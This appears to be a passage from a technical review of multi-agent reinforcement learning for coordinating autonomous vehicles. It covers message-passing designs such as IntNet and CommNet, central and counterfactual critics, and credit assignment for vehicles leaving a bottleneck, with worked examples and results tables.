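*Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (2023) explains that the training signal can pass backwards through the radio link, so the sender's weights change according to how well the receiver did. Suppose car A sees a hazard that is hidden from car B behind it. A sends the number w, and B slows down with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−uw)), where w and u are weights that training adjusts. If B slows and earns the reward G, the learning rule changes w in proportion to G(1 − P)u and u in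 proportion to G(1 − P)w.

A's weight therefore changes only if B already reacts to the message, and B's changes only if A already sends something. With both weights at 1, each change is proportional to 0.27G. With both at 0.1, it is about 0.05G, and with both at 0, neither car learns. Real networks avoid exact zeros by starting from random weights, but vehicles may still be slow to start communicating.

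Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested CommNet on a game in which five agents, drawn at random from a pool of 500, each pull one of five levers and earn a reward for every different lever pulled. Each agent knows only its own number. Agents choosing independently at random would cover about 67% of the levers on average, since 1 − (4/5)⁵ = 0.67. Trained agents covered 59% without communication and 94% with CommNet.

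Numbering the agents allowed their messages to break ties. Without numbers, two vehicles at the entrance to a bottleneck that run the same network on identical observations compute identical messages, so exchanging them does not settle which one goes, and the expected reward stays at 4/3. Adding a random bit to each message would break the tie half the time, when the two bits differ, and raise the expected reward to ½ × 2 + ½ × 4/3, or about 1.67. Each further bit would halve the remaining shortfall from 2.

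In one test, CommNet controlled up to ten cars at a junction on a 14-by-14 grid. Each car observed only the squares around it and either moved one square along its route or stayed put. A run failed if any cars collided. With the simplest network, 20.6% of runs failed without messages and 2.2% failed with them. With a network that had memory, messages cut the failure rate from 9.4% to 1.6%. With messages, even cars that could not observe any others got through safely in 90% of runs.

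The gain was much smaller on a harder map of four connected junctions, where 26.9% of runs failed without messages, 22.5% with a broadcast to everyone and 21.1% when cars broadcast only to those nearby. Results varied by about six percentage points between training runs, so this improvement may be due to chance. The cars learned to keep most messages close to zero, perhaps because averaging messages from many senders would otherwise obscure the few that mattered.

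### Observations, action probabilities and intentions

An encoded observation is the obvious thing to send, and it is most useful where something blocks a vehicle's view. Parada, Tian and colleagues (2024) had vehicles share laser-scanner data in such scenes, compressed to fit the link's bandwidth.

An encoded observation is less useful when the vehicles can already see each other. Suppose a car on a ramp is level with a car on the motorway and both are travelling at the same speed. Each can measure the other's position and speed, but these don't show whether the other is about to brake or accelerate until it has started to do so, and by then both may have braked.

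Vehicles can remove this uncertainty by sending what they intend to do. In *MAPPO-PIS* (2024), a controller for merging in mixed traffic, a separate module generates each vehicle's intention, and the vehicle shares it with the others, mainly to make merging safer. A vehicle can also send the probabilities its policy assigned to its possible actions, which takes only one number per action. *IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026) combines encoded observations, recent action probabilities and predicted intentions.

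### How IntNet works

IntNet's vehicles drive in a simplified simulator called Highway-env. Each has a simulated laser scanner with 64 rays and a range of 80 metres, and can accelerate, slow down, keep its speed or change lane to either side. Radio messages reach only 60 metres, so a vehicle can detect most senders with its own scanner, except those hidden behind other vehicles. A message adds the sender's plans and what the sender can see, which may extend to 140 metres from the receiver.

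At each time step t, every vehicle goes through the following sequence.

1. It encodes its observation oₜ as a message.
2. It attaches its policy fingerprint, the list of probabilities that its policy gave to the five actions at step t − 1. It cannot send the probabilities for step t, because those will depend on the messages it is about to receive.
3. A scheduler decides which vehicles exchange messages, and each receiver combines what it gets by graph attention. This produces a weighted average like that of the attention layers in full-state controllers, but a small learned function computes the scores.
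4. The vehicle predicts its own observation at step t + 1 from its present observation and the others' fingerprints. It then predicts the observation at t + 2 from the predicted one.
5. It runs its policy on both predicted observations. The two resulting lists of action probabilities are its intention.
6. The vehicles exchange intentions through a second scheduler and a second graph attention layer, and each then chooses its action.

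Intentions add little radio traffic. If the encoded observation has 128 numbers, matching the width of the encoder, the fingerprint adds five and the intention adds ten. A vehicle then sends 143 numbers per step, or about 4.6 kilobits at 32 bits per number, and the intention accounts for 7% of that.

The observation predictor learns alongside the policy. As the vehicles drive, the system stores each observation and the next one, and training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual next observations. The policy learns from rewards using a critic, as in the other controllers. The discount factor is 0.9, which suits a merge that ends within 15 steps but would be a poor choice for holding traffic back at a jammed bottleneck.

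The published equations for IntNet are incomplete at one point. To predict the observation at t + 2, a vehicle needs the other vehicles' action probabilities for t + 1, and to run its policy on a predicted observation, it needs the messages the others would send at that step. Neither is available at step t. The vehicles could get the probabilities by exchanging intentions after each predicted step, but Parada and colleagues describe a single exchange. Anyone reimplementing IntNet would have to choose a substitute, such as repeating the latest values received.

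### Tests with three or four controlled vehicles

Parada and colleagues compared IntNet with a controller without communication and with three earlier message-passing designs. CommNet averages all messages. IC3Net adds a learned gate that lets a vehicle stay silent. MAGIC, like IntNet, has a scheduler and graph attention, but its vehicles do not share intentions. They trained each method with three random seeds and tested it over 100 episodes. They measured the arrival rate, the percentage of episodes in which every controlled vehicle reached its destination.

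| Method | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 62.6 ± 3.6 | 65.3 ± 8.4 | 10.3 ± 6.4 |
| IC3Net | 59.5 ± 6.1 | 70.7 ± 6.3 | 10.5 ± 8.3 |
| CommNet | 64.1 ± 8.4 | 41.0 ± 8.2 | 26.3 ± 7.6 |
| MAGIC | 77.6 ± 8.1 | 75.4 ± 6.7 | 66.1 ± 10.1 |
| IntNet | 97.1 ± 2.6 | 89.7 ± 5.9 | 93.2 ± 9.9 |

The highway had four controlled vehicles and four simulated human drivers, and the merge had three controlled vehicles and two simulated human drivers. The intersection had four controlled vehicles. Parada and colleagues say it had no human drivers, but they list two in its settings.

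Messages made the largest difference in merging, where vehicles have to agree on an order within seconds. IC3Net did no better there than sending no messages, while MAGIC did far better and IntNet better still. The reward settings may have exaggerated the contrast. The collision penalty was 12.5 times the speed reward on the highway, 5 times at the intersection and only 2.5 times in the merge. Parada and colleagues report that the weaker methods often learned to merge fast and crash, which a low penalty would encourage.

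At the intersection, CommNet did worse than no communication, with 41.0% against 65.3%. The loss must come from training, and averaging the messages is a likely cause, since it gives a car that has already left the junction as much weight as one about to enter it. To avoid this, the vehicles would have had to learn to send near-zero vectors when they had nothing useful to report, as the cars did on Sukhbaatar and colleagues' grid. But those cars trained for about 8.6 million episodes on simple inputs, whereas IntNet and its rivals needed only 100,000 to 200,000 episodes to reach high success rates on the highway. CommNet might have caught up with more training.

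The results do not establish that IntNet outperformed MAGIC because its vehicles share intentions. The two networks differ in other details, and Parada and colleagues did not test IntNet without intentions, which would have isolated the effect of sharing them. In the merge, they varied how far ahead vehicles predict, from one step to six. Success declined beyond two steps, probably because each prediction builds on the errors of the one before.

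### Why arrival rate is not throughput

An episode counts as a success if all the controlled vehicles arrive, regardless of traffic speed or whether the human drivers get through. With three controlled vehicles, two human drivers and no continuing inflow, no queue can build up behind the merge, so the test cannot measure whether messages prevent a capacity drop. A cautious controller that made everyone behind it brake could still score 100% if its vehicles arrived before the episode ended.

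The arrival rate also counts both crashes and late arrivals as failures. In a separate test at the intersection, four vehicles collided in 1.1% of episodes with IntNet and 2.2% with IC3Net. If both tests used the same settings, at least one vehicle ran out of time without a crash in about 9% of IntNet's episodes and 27% of IC3Net's. Much of IntNet's lead at the intersection would then come from getting vehicles through within the 15 steps allowed, which is closer to efficiency than to safety but doesn't measure traffic flow in vehicles per hour.

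An episode succeeds only if every vehicle arrives, so the same driving scores lower in a larger team. With three vehicles, MAGIC succeeded in 66.1% of episodes and IntNet in 93.2%. If vehicles succeeded independently, each vehicle would arrive 87% of the time with MAGIC and 98% with IntNet. A team of sixteen, the most vehicles that Yan and colleagues controlled at once on their narrowing road, would then succeed in 11% of episodes with MAGIC and 69% with IntNet. Independence is only a rough assumption, because collisions involve two vehicles at a time.

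Larger teams also make communication harder, because each vehicle receives up to 15 messages instead of two or three and has to pick out those that matter. Parada and colleagues tested the effect of team size at the intersection by adding vehicles and counting collisions.

| Controlled vehicles | IntNet, collision rate | IC3Net, collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
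| 6 | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 3.5% | 12.3% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 15.4% |

IntNet's advantage grew with the number of vehicles. But the comparison leaves out MAGIC, the strongest rival, and the controller without communication, so it does not show how much messages help with ten vehicles. Ten is also few for a road whose throughput depends on dozens of vehicles.

### Deciding who receives a message

IntNet's scheduler produces a matrix with one entry for each pair of vehicles, 1 if they communicate at that step and 0 if not. At the intersection it used 41% of the available links and reached an 88.2% success rate, against 86.3% with all links. The difference is well within the spread of about five points. Most links were active as the vehicles approached the intersection and became inactive as they left it.

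Using 41% of the links may not reduce radio traffic to 41%, because a broadcast takes the same airtime whether it goes to one neighbour or three. Airtime is saved only when a vehicle has no recipients. If each of a vehicle's three links were active 41% of the time independently, this would happen 0.59³, or about 21%, of the time. Active links cluster before the junction, so the true saving probably lies between 21% and 59%. Parada and colleagues also do not specify where the scheduler runs. A scheduler that judges every pair needs some data about each vehicle, and sending that data also takes airtime.

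Vehicles can choose what to share without a central scheduler by sending a short message before a long one. In *Select2Drive* (2025), each vehicle first broadcasts two small maps. One shows how confident it is about what occupies each part of the scene, and the other shows where it needs information from its neighbours. The neighbours then send the selected content in a later time slot, so the vehicle has to wait for two transmissions before it can act.

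In *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), vehicles with individual destinations share only information relevant to their local goals. In simulated navigation among obstacles, their performance stayed stable as the team grew. Because the vehicles pursue individual objectives, the result may not carry over to a bottleneck, where some have to wait for the benefit of all.

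In *COIN*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe other work on limited communication, including SMAE, in which vehicles use attention to combine a limited set of messages from those nearby. They argue that such methods still miss much of how vehicles interact in dense traffic. Their own controller uses information about other vehicles only in training, and on the road it drives on local observations without any messages.

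Repeating the exchange lets information travel further, because a vehicle can pass on in the second round what it learned in the first. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) tested a controller trained with four rounds, using between one and eight rounds for teams of 32 to 192 robots on a warehouse grid. The controller solved no test cases with one round and the most with four. More than four rounds did not raise the success rate, though they tended to reduce collisions. This network therefore needed at least two rounds, but a network trained with a single round might have learned to manage with one.

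### Averaging or attention

How a vehicle combines messages matters more as it receives more of them. If one of nine neighbours reports a hazard as 1 and the rest send 0, averaging the messages gives 0.11, compared with 0.5 for two neighbours, so the receiver cannot easily tell one urgent message among many from a faint warning. Graph attention can give the urgent message a weight near 1 however many vehicles send messages. The weights also depend on the receiver, so the same message can have a high weight for the car behind and a low weight for a car that has already turned off.

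*Hierarchical GNN-Based Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Queue-Jump Lane* (2026) trained vehicles to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. Its ablation, which removed one part of the system at a time, supports using attention over simpler ways of combining messages.

| Version | Emergency vehicle's time (s) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Graph attention | 15.8 ± 1.9 | 0.3% |
| Graph attention without features describing each link | 18.5 ± 2.3 | 0.7% |
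| Graph without attention | 19.2 ± 2.6 | 0.8% |
| No graph | 22.1 ± 2.8 | 0.8% |

The graph without attention gave about half of the full improvement over having no graph. Removing the link features worsened results almost as much as removing attention, probably because a neighbour's importance depends on its position relative to the receiver. Adjacent rows differ by 0.7 to 2.9 seconds, not much more than the spread of 1.9 to 2.8 seconds within each row, but the overall order fits the gap between CommNet and MAGIC in Parada and colleagues' tests.

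### Quantities chosen by people

Designers can also specify what vehicles should send. In *Learning to Control and Coordinate Mixed Traffic Through Robot Vehicles*, each autonomous vehicle within 30 metres of a junction decides once a second whether to go or stop at the entrance. A stopped vehicle sends its identity, its position, its waiting time and the number of cars in its queue. It estimates that number by dividing its distance to the junction by five metres.

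The receivers group these reports into eight movements, straight on and left from each of the four approaches, and work out a queue length and an average waiting time for each. Each receiver also uses its own sensors to mark ten segments of each movement's path through the junction as free or occupied, and to measure its own distance to the junction. The policy receives 8 × 2 + 8 × 10 + 1 = 97 numbers, however many vehicles are present.

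A report holds about five numbers, or 160 bits, compared with about 4,600 bits for IntNet's messages. But only autonomous vehicles send reports, so a queue without one goes unreported. The 30-metre zone holds six cars in each lane, so at a penetration rate of 5% a full lane contains no autonomous vehicle 0.95⁶, or 74%, of the time. At 60% this happens less than 1% of the time. Rough figures were still enough to prevent congestion at one junction, where autonomous vehicles making up 5% of traffic kept it from forming with 700 vehicles arriving per hour. With neither control nor traffic lights, congestion formed at 200.

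Because people chose the quantities, they could write rules that use them. In the robot-vehicle study, a vehicle that decides to go may enter only when no vehicle on a conflicting path is inside the junction. If several vehicles on conflicting paths decide to go at once, the one with the highest combined score for waiting time and queue length enters first. The rule requires vehicles to share their decisions, a simple form of intention. When the researchers removed the rule, all three learning algorithms failed to reduce waiting times. Much of the coordination may therefore come from the rule, with the learned policy deciding when to request entry.

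IntNet has no such rule, and its vehicles still collided in some episodes. An engineer can't easily add one that relies on the encoded part of its messages, because nobody knows what each of the 128 numbers represents. Its fingerprints and intentions would be easier to use, since each of their numbers is the probability of a known action.

Hand-specified quantities also let vehicles from different makers work together, including human-driven ones. The robot-vehicle study proposes that human drivers' satellite positioning or map services could report queue lengths and waiting times, although this would raise privacy problems. In *Z-Merge* (2025), roadside units collect traffic data for three zones of a motorway merge (the approach, the merging area and the ramp) and send it to the merging vehicles. Learned messages, by contrast, require every vehicle to have a compatible network, and retraining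 one maker's network could change what its messages mean to the others.

Learned messages have the advantage when the designer doesn't know which quantities matter. Parada and colleagues didn't compare IntNet with a controller whose vehicles send only positions, speeds and planned actions, so it is unclear how much of IntNet's success depends on the learned encoding.

### Messages in words, and advice from the roadside

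Vehicles could also send messages in natural language, which can vary with the situation and still be read by people. *LangCoop* (2025) argues for making it the main medium between vehicles, because engineers could check what vehicles tell one another, vehicles with different sensors could cooperate, and a car could give reasons as well as data. In its example, a car explains, "I've stopped due to unclear construction signage". That sentence has 48 characters and takes 384 bits, less than a tenth the size of an IntNet message.

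Exchanging messages in natural language adds delay, because both vehicles need a language model to write and read them. A car moving at 25 metres per second travels 25 metres if it spends a second composing a message, which could use up the whole gap in a merge. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 400 publications and concluded that the delay and reliability of planning with language models remain open questions. Most of the evidence comes from simulation.

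Vehicles that share internal vectors instead of sentences can reduce the amount of data they send by including only the important parts. Chen and colleagues found that about 30% of the tokens in their driving models received most of the attention. Vehicles could leave out many of the rest, which describe parts of the image that had little influence on the decision.

Extra guidance can make a car drive worse. In *DH-VLM* (2026), a roadside unit interprets the scene and sends guidance to a car. The car may be partly or wholly outside the unit's view, so guidance based on that view alone is often incomplete or wrong. Feeding such guidance straight into the car's planner sometimes gave worse results than the car driving alone, with the error in the planned path almost doubling and the collision rate rising by 349%. *DH-VLM* addresses this by first combining the car's view with the roadside one,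 and by training the roadside model on structured questions and answers about cooperation.

The researchers also varied how often the roadside unit sent guidance. The car drove best with one message per planning step, but the roadside model runs too slowly for that. They settled on one message every five steps, and found that when messages were less frequent, the car made too little use of the roadside unit.

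## Training with more information than the vehicles will have

Central training with local execution uses the full state to train vehicles that will later drive on radar alone. Whether this produces better controllers depends on what makes learning hard.

### Why vehicles that learn together learn slowly

When all the vehicles learn at once, each one's surroundings keep changing as the others change their behaviour. For example, the two vehicles at the entrance to the bottleneck share a reward of 2 if only one goes, 1 if both go and 0 if neither does. If the second vehicle goes with probability y, the first vehicle's average reward is 2 − y for going and 2y for waiting. At y = 0.2, going is much better, at 1.8 against 0.4. If the second vehicle then learns to go 90% of the time, waiting becomes better, at 1.8 against 1.1. What the first vehicle learned earlier is now wrong, even though the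 road has not changed.

Learning from stored experience makes the problem worse. Vinitsky and colleagues trained their Bay Bridge vehicles with TD3, an algorithm that learns from random draws from a buffer of 100,000 past samples. An old sample records what followed an action while the other vehicles still drove by an earlier policy, so its reward and next observation may both be out of date.

The shared reward also makes it hard to tell which vehicles' decisions earned it. Between 20 and 200 vehicles receive the same reward, a fiftieth of a point for each vehicle that leaves the road. A good run of 1,000 seconds scores about 10, and a run in which every vehicle drives straight into the bottleneck scores slightly above 8. Learning anything beyond ordinary driving therefore adds less than two points, spread over the decisions of all the vehicles. Many of those decisions have no effect, because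 the policy controls vehicles only immediately before the bottleneck.

Rewards are also delayed. A vehicle's entry into the bottleneck earns no reward for at least 50 seconds. At an outflow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, about 25 other vehicles leave the road in that time, and their rewards arrive first.

### Local critics, central critics and added values

One form of independent learning is Q-learning, in which each vehicle keeps an estimate Q(oᵢ, aᵢ) of the future reward from action aᵢ on observation oᵢ. After each step it makes the correction

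Q(oᵢ, aᵢ) ← Q(oᵢ, aᵢ) + α [ r + γ max Q(oᵢ′, a′) − Q(oᵢ, aᵢ) ],

where oᵢ′ is the next observation and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. TD3 adapts this to continuous accelerations by training a policy network to output the acceleration that Q rates highest. It also keeps two estimates of Q and uses the lower one, which counteracts a tendency to overrate actions.

Other algorithms adjust the policy's weights θ directly and use a critic to judge each action:

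θ ← θ + α ∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ) Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ).

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) follows this pattern but limits how far one update can change an action's probability. It also replaces Q with an advantage, the amount by which an action did better than the critic predicted. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that independent PPO computes the advantage from each agent's local value function, whereas multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a central one.

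With a central critic the rule becomes

θ ← θ + α ∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ) Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ).

The policy still receives only oᵢ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a design principle that several algorithms share, including MAPPO and MADDPG. MADDPG pairs central critics with local policies that output a single action instead of probabilities.

Value decomposition is a third option. Value decomposition networks, or VDN, learn one local value per vehicle and train the sum of these values to predict the shared reward:

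Q_total = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ).

When the total value is a sum of one term per vehicle, each vehicle on the road can pick the action that maximises its own term, and together these choices maximise the total. QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network whose output never falls when one vehicle's value rises, so choosing separately still gives the highest total.

Neither VDN nor QMIX can represent all the payoffs at the bottleneck entrance. Going raises the reward if the other vehicle waits and lowers it if the other goes, but both methods require a vehicle's better action to be at least as good as the alternative whatever the others do. If the vehicles try all four combinations of actions equally often, VDN's closest fit is 1.75 for both going, 1.25 for one going and 0.75 for neither. Both vehicles would then go and receive a reward of 1. A cue such as the lane can prevent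 this. Once the left lane usually goes first, VDN can exactly fit the rewards for that order and for any departure from it by one vehicle.

*Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which trains simulated cars to create traffic of a chosen difficulty, uses independent PPO instead of MAPPO because MAPPO's shared reward makes each car's contribution hard to isolate. But the method also gives every car a global observation, so the resulting controller is centralised by the definitions used here, even though its learning is independent.

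### A trade of bias against variance

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) prove in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, once the critics have converged, a central critic and a set of local critics give local policies the same update on average. The benefit of a central critic is therefore less obvious than researchers often assume. For example, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, lists better credit assignment among the properties of MAPPO, on the grounds that the critic uses global information.

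In the example of the two vehicles at the entrance, we can see why by comparing the values that each kind of critic gives to the first vehicle's action when the second vehicle goes half the time.

| First vehicle's action | Local critic | Central critic if the second goes | Central critic if the second waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Wait | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The central critic's two values for each action average 1.5 for going and 1 for waiting, the same as the local critic's values. The first vehicle cannot observe the second one's choice, so its policy has to be good on average over both choices. A local critic does this averaging before the update. With a central critic, the averaging happens over many updates, which move the policy by different amounts.

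Lyu and colleagues also prove that the central critic's updates vary at least as much as the local critic's. In the example, the central critic's value has a variance of 0.25 for going and 1 for waiting, compared with zero for a local critic. Differences in what vehicles observe add more variance. A car on a ramp may receive the same observation whether the motorway hidden behind a lorry is empty or full, but a central critic will give merging a different value in each case.

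A central critic also does not teach agents to cooperate where separate learners fail. In the Climb Game, two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 11 if both choose the first and 5 if both choose the third, but lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. They earn nothing if one chooses the first and the other the third. Against a partner that chooses at random, the first action earns an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, so both agents learn to avoid it. A central critic soon learns that 11 is available, but its average update still pushes the agents away from the first action. In 50 runs per method, Lyu and colleagues found that agents trained with either central or separate critics settled on the third action, while a central controller always found the best one. Vehicles at a jammed bottleneck face the same problem.

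A central critic is easier to learn than a local one. In the two-vehicle example, a local critic's target for going is sometimes 1 and sometimes 2, and the correct average changes as the second vehicle's policy changes. Until the critic adjusts, its estimates are wrong, and the policy learns from them. A central critic only has to learn that the reward is 1 when both vehicles go, which stays true however their policies change. On longer tasks, its values also depend on how the vehicles will drive later, so it can lag too, but its targets are less noisy. Central critics therefore tend to have less bias and more variance than local critics.

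Lyu and colleagues compared central and local critics on a wide range of small tasks, mostly with 20 runs per method, and found similar performance on most of them. Local critics were more reliable in three navigation tasks where agents had to coordinate only during the few steps in which they might collide. The central critic fell further behind when the grid in a pursuit game grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12. Free-flowing traffic has much in common with the navigation tasks. None of the tasks included anything like a capacity drop, so the experiments provide little evidence about which critic suits a bottleneck.

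Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a critic given only the true state can also bias the policy's updates without limit, because it gives the same value to situations that differ only in what the agents have observed. For example, a car that edges forward to look past a lorry learns something useful, but the positions on the road hardly change, so the critic gives it little credit for looking. Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the agents' histories, and they advise against state-only critics where agents have to seek out information. Yan and colleagues' critic receives only the current state, but their vehicles seldom need to seek out information, so the bias is probably small.

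### Judging one vehicle's contribution

A central critic can do more than estimate the total reward. It can estimate what would have happened if one vehicle had acted differently while all the others did the same. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) turned this into an algorithm called COMA, which gives agent i the advantage

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ π(a′ | oᵢ) Q(s, a₋ᵢ, a′),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions and the sum runs over every action a′ that agent i could have taken. The second term is the counterfactual baseline. It is the value the critic expects on average if agent i chooses afresh from its policy and nobody else changes.

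If the two vehicles at the entrance each go with probability one half, their average reward is 1.25, which is the natural baseline if they share one.

| What happened | Reward | Advantage with the common baseline | Counterfactual advantage, first vehicle | Counterfactual advantage, second vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First goes, second waits | 2 | +0.75 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Both go | 1 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
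| Both wait | 0 | −1.25 | −1 | −1 |

In the top row, the first vehicle gets more credit because neither vehicle would have left the road if it had waited, whereas the reward would still have been 1 if the second vehicle had gone too.

The benefit grows with the number of vehicles. Suppose a third vehicle in a distant lane adds 1 to the reward half the time. With a common baseline, the first vehicle's advantage moves up or down by 0.5 for reasons unrelated to its driving. The counterfactual baseline holds the third vehicle's action fixed, so this noise cancels.

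Subtracting the baseline does not change the average update. The baseline b does not depend on the action the vehicle took, so its average contribution is b Σ π ∇ log π = b ∇ Σ π. The probabilities add up to 1, so this gradient is zero. The baseline also takes little computation. With 16 vehicles and six actions each, the critic evaluates 16 × 6 = 96 alternatives instead of all 2.8 × 10¹² joint actions.

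In small StarCraft battles, COMA learned faster and ended with better results than other multi-agent actor-critic methods. The 2017 paper predicted trouble with large numbers of agents, because central critics become harder to train. A jammed road adds another difficulty. COMA's baseline varies one vehicle's action at a time, which hardly changes the jam's outflow, so every vehicle's counterfactual advantage is close to zero.

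### COIN: a personal critic and a global one

COIN, the controller of Zhang and colleagues that uses information about other vehicles only in training, combines both kinds of critic. It outputs steering and throttle in a simulator called MetaDrive, where every vehicle is autonomous and a new one appears whenever another reaches its destination. Training adjusts the policy μ to maximise

Qᴵ(oᵢ, μ(oᵢ)) + Qᴳ(oᵢ, μ(oᵢ), s, a₋ᵢ) − V(oᵢ, s, a₋ᵢ).

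The personal critic Qᴵ estimates the vehicle's own future reward from its own observation. The global critic Qᴳ estimates the average reward of all vehicles on the road, and V is a counterfactual baseline. Zhang and colleagues argue that personal critics alone produce selfish driving, while a global critic alone produces "lazy agents" that rely on others' good driving.

In the global critic, one network summarises each vehicle's effect on another's next observation, state and reward in 20 numbers. Two attention layers then combine these numbers across all the vehicles. On the road, the policy runs without either critic and takes about 0.26 milliseconds per step.

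Zhang and colleagues trained each method with eight random seeds and tested each resulting controller on 20 episodes, for a total of 160 episodes per method. The success rate is the percentage of vehicles that reached their destinations.

| Method | Intersection, 30 vehicles | Roundabout, 40 vehicles | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 69.96 ± 15.21 | 66.99 ± 9.61 | 71.46 ± 12.50 |
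| PPO with a plain central critic | 65.68 ± 13.34 | 71.57 ± 8.01 | 70.08 ± 9.46 |
| Independent TD3 | 72.66 ± 9.08 | 81.12 ± 7.73 | 87.87 ± 5.69 |
| COIN | 88.78 ± 10.09 | 90.68 ± 4.82 | 96.33 ± 3.12 |

The plain central critic scored about four points below independent PPO at the intersection and one point below it at the bottleneck, but nearly five points above it at the roundabout. With only eight trained controllers per method and spreads of 8 to 15 points, these differences could be due to chance, though one would expect mixed results from the trade-off between bias and variance. At the roundabout, successful vehicles got through in 667 steps instead of 739, but the collision rate rose from 10.5% to 20.2%.

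COIN did much better than either PPO method. At the intersection, 3.9% of its vehicles collided, compared with 18.0% under independent PPO. Part of this lead comes from the learning algorithm, since COIN builds on TD3 and independent TD3 also beat both PPO methods in every scenario. Independent TD3 is therefore the fairer comparison, and COIN beat it by 16 points at the intersection, 10 at the roundabout and 8 at the bottleneck.

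The gain seems to depend on how the global critic processes the other vehicles. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the interaction network and the attention layers, the success rate fell to 67.6% at the intersection and 80.1% at the roundabout, slightly below independent TD3 at both. When they removed only the attention layers, it was 81.9% and 86.3%. Adding a simple global critic to a good independent learner may therefore bring no improvement.

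The counterfactual baseline probably contributes less than the formula suggests. COMA needs a baseline because its update multiplies the critic's output by ∇ log π, which adds noise from other agents' actions. TD3 instead follows the critic's gradient with respect to one vehicle's action. V does not depend on that action, so its gradient is zero and it makes no difference to the update. The baseline could still help indirectly if training it shapes layers it shares with the global critic. Zhang and colleagues didn't test COIN without the baseline.

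The COIN experiments did not measure mixed-traffic throughput. The closest measure was efficiency, the number of vehicles that arrived within a fixed time minus the number that failed. At the intersection, COIN scored 68.6 and independent TD3 scored 59.6, but COIN's successful vehicles took longer, 510 steps compared with 469.

### Vehicles that leave and vehicles that keep arriving

Vehicles have an incentive to wait because they stop collecting reward when they leave the road, and a central critic does not remove this incentive. The table below gives the resulting rewards for the two vehicles at the entrance, with the first vehicle's reward listed first in each cell.

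| | Second goes | Second waits |
|---|---|---|
| First goes | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| First waits | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the second vehicle goes with probability y, the first earns y on average by going and 2y by waiting. Waiting is better if the second vehicle might go, and equally good if it never does. When both wait, neither can gain by going instead, so this is an equilibrium even though neither vehicle gets through.

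The same incentive exists on the full road. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, a vehicle that stays for a whole 1,000-second run collects about 10 points, while one that leaves after 200 seconds collects about 2. Each vehicle does best if it stays on the road while others leave.

*On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) calls the general version of this problem posthumous credit assignment, because an agent has to learn from rewards its team earns after it has gone. The usual remedy is to keep the departed agent in an absorbing state, where it is inactive but still collects the team's reward until the episode ends. Vinitsky and colleagues considered rewarding vehicles after they left but decided against it, because early leavers would collect a lot of reward for events they had barely influenced.

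Vinitsky and colleagues instead sent vehicles back to the entrance during training, so that a vehicle that leaves still benefits from the flow it helped to create. This makes the training traffic artificial. Yan and colleagues point out that a fixed number of circulating vehicles cannot produce a varying flow, so the controller is never trained on a rush hour that builds up and fades. Vinitsky and colleagues also switched re-entry off for tests, so their controllers faced different traffic from that used in training.

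Absorbing states also again require a fixed-length list, because an ordinary critic needs a place for every agent that might take part. Cohen and colleagues illustrated the effect of empty places by training networks to average between two and ten numbers. A fully connected network, which received a fixed filler value in each empty place, needed more training as the number of empty places increased. An attention network that received only the real numbers learned faster and more accurately.

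When vehicles keep entering and leaving a road, the total number of agents has no fixed limit. If 2,400 vehicles arrive per hour and 40% of them are autonomous, about 270 autonomous vehicles enter in 1,000 seconds and 23,000 in a day, though only a few dozen may be present at once. An algorithm that keeps a separate agent, with its own store of experience, for every autonomous vehicle that enters soon holds more agents for vehicles that have left than for vehicles still on the road.

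Cohen and colleagues' method, MA-POCA, applies attention only to the agents still active. When an agent leaves, the critic estimates the future reward of the remaining agents and credits the departed agent with it. On the bottleneck road, a vehicle that goes first would get credit for a share of the flow behind it. MA-POCA did much better than the methods it was compared with on tasks in which agents appear or disappear partway through.

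Yan and colleagues avoid the problem by treating all the vehicles as a single learner, with one token per vehicle. The critic applies attention to the tokens of all the vehicles present, adds the results together and outputs one value V(s) for the road. The update then has the form

Σₜ Aₜ Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ,ₜ | oᵢ,ₜ),

where the inner sum covers only the vehicles active at step t. A vehicle that leaves drops out of the inner sum, but the rewards that follow still count towards the advantages of the steps in which it acted. Waiting therefore brings no private benefit, and nobody has to re-enter.

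A drawback is that all active vehicles share one advantage Aₜ, so a vehicle that acted badly gets the same credit as the one that cleared the road. Yan and colleagues use no counterfactual baseline to separate the vehicles' contributions. Their design also tightens PPO's limit on each update, because the limit applies to the probability of the joint action. With a typical limit of 20% and 16 active vehicles, the probability of each vehicle's action can rise by only about 1.1% on average before the limit takes effect, because 1.011¹⁶ is about 1.2. This may contribute to the poorer results they sometimes had when most vehicles were autonomous.

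### Unstable training and the best of 35 runs

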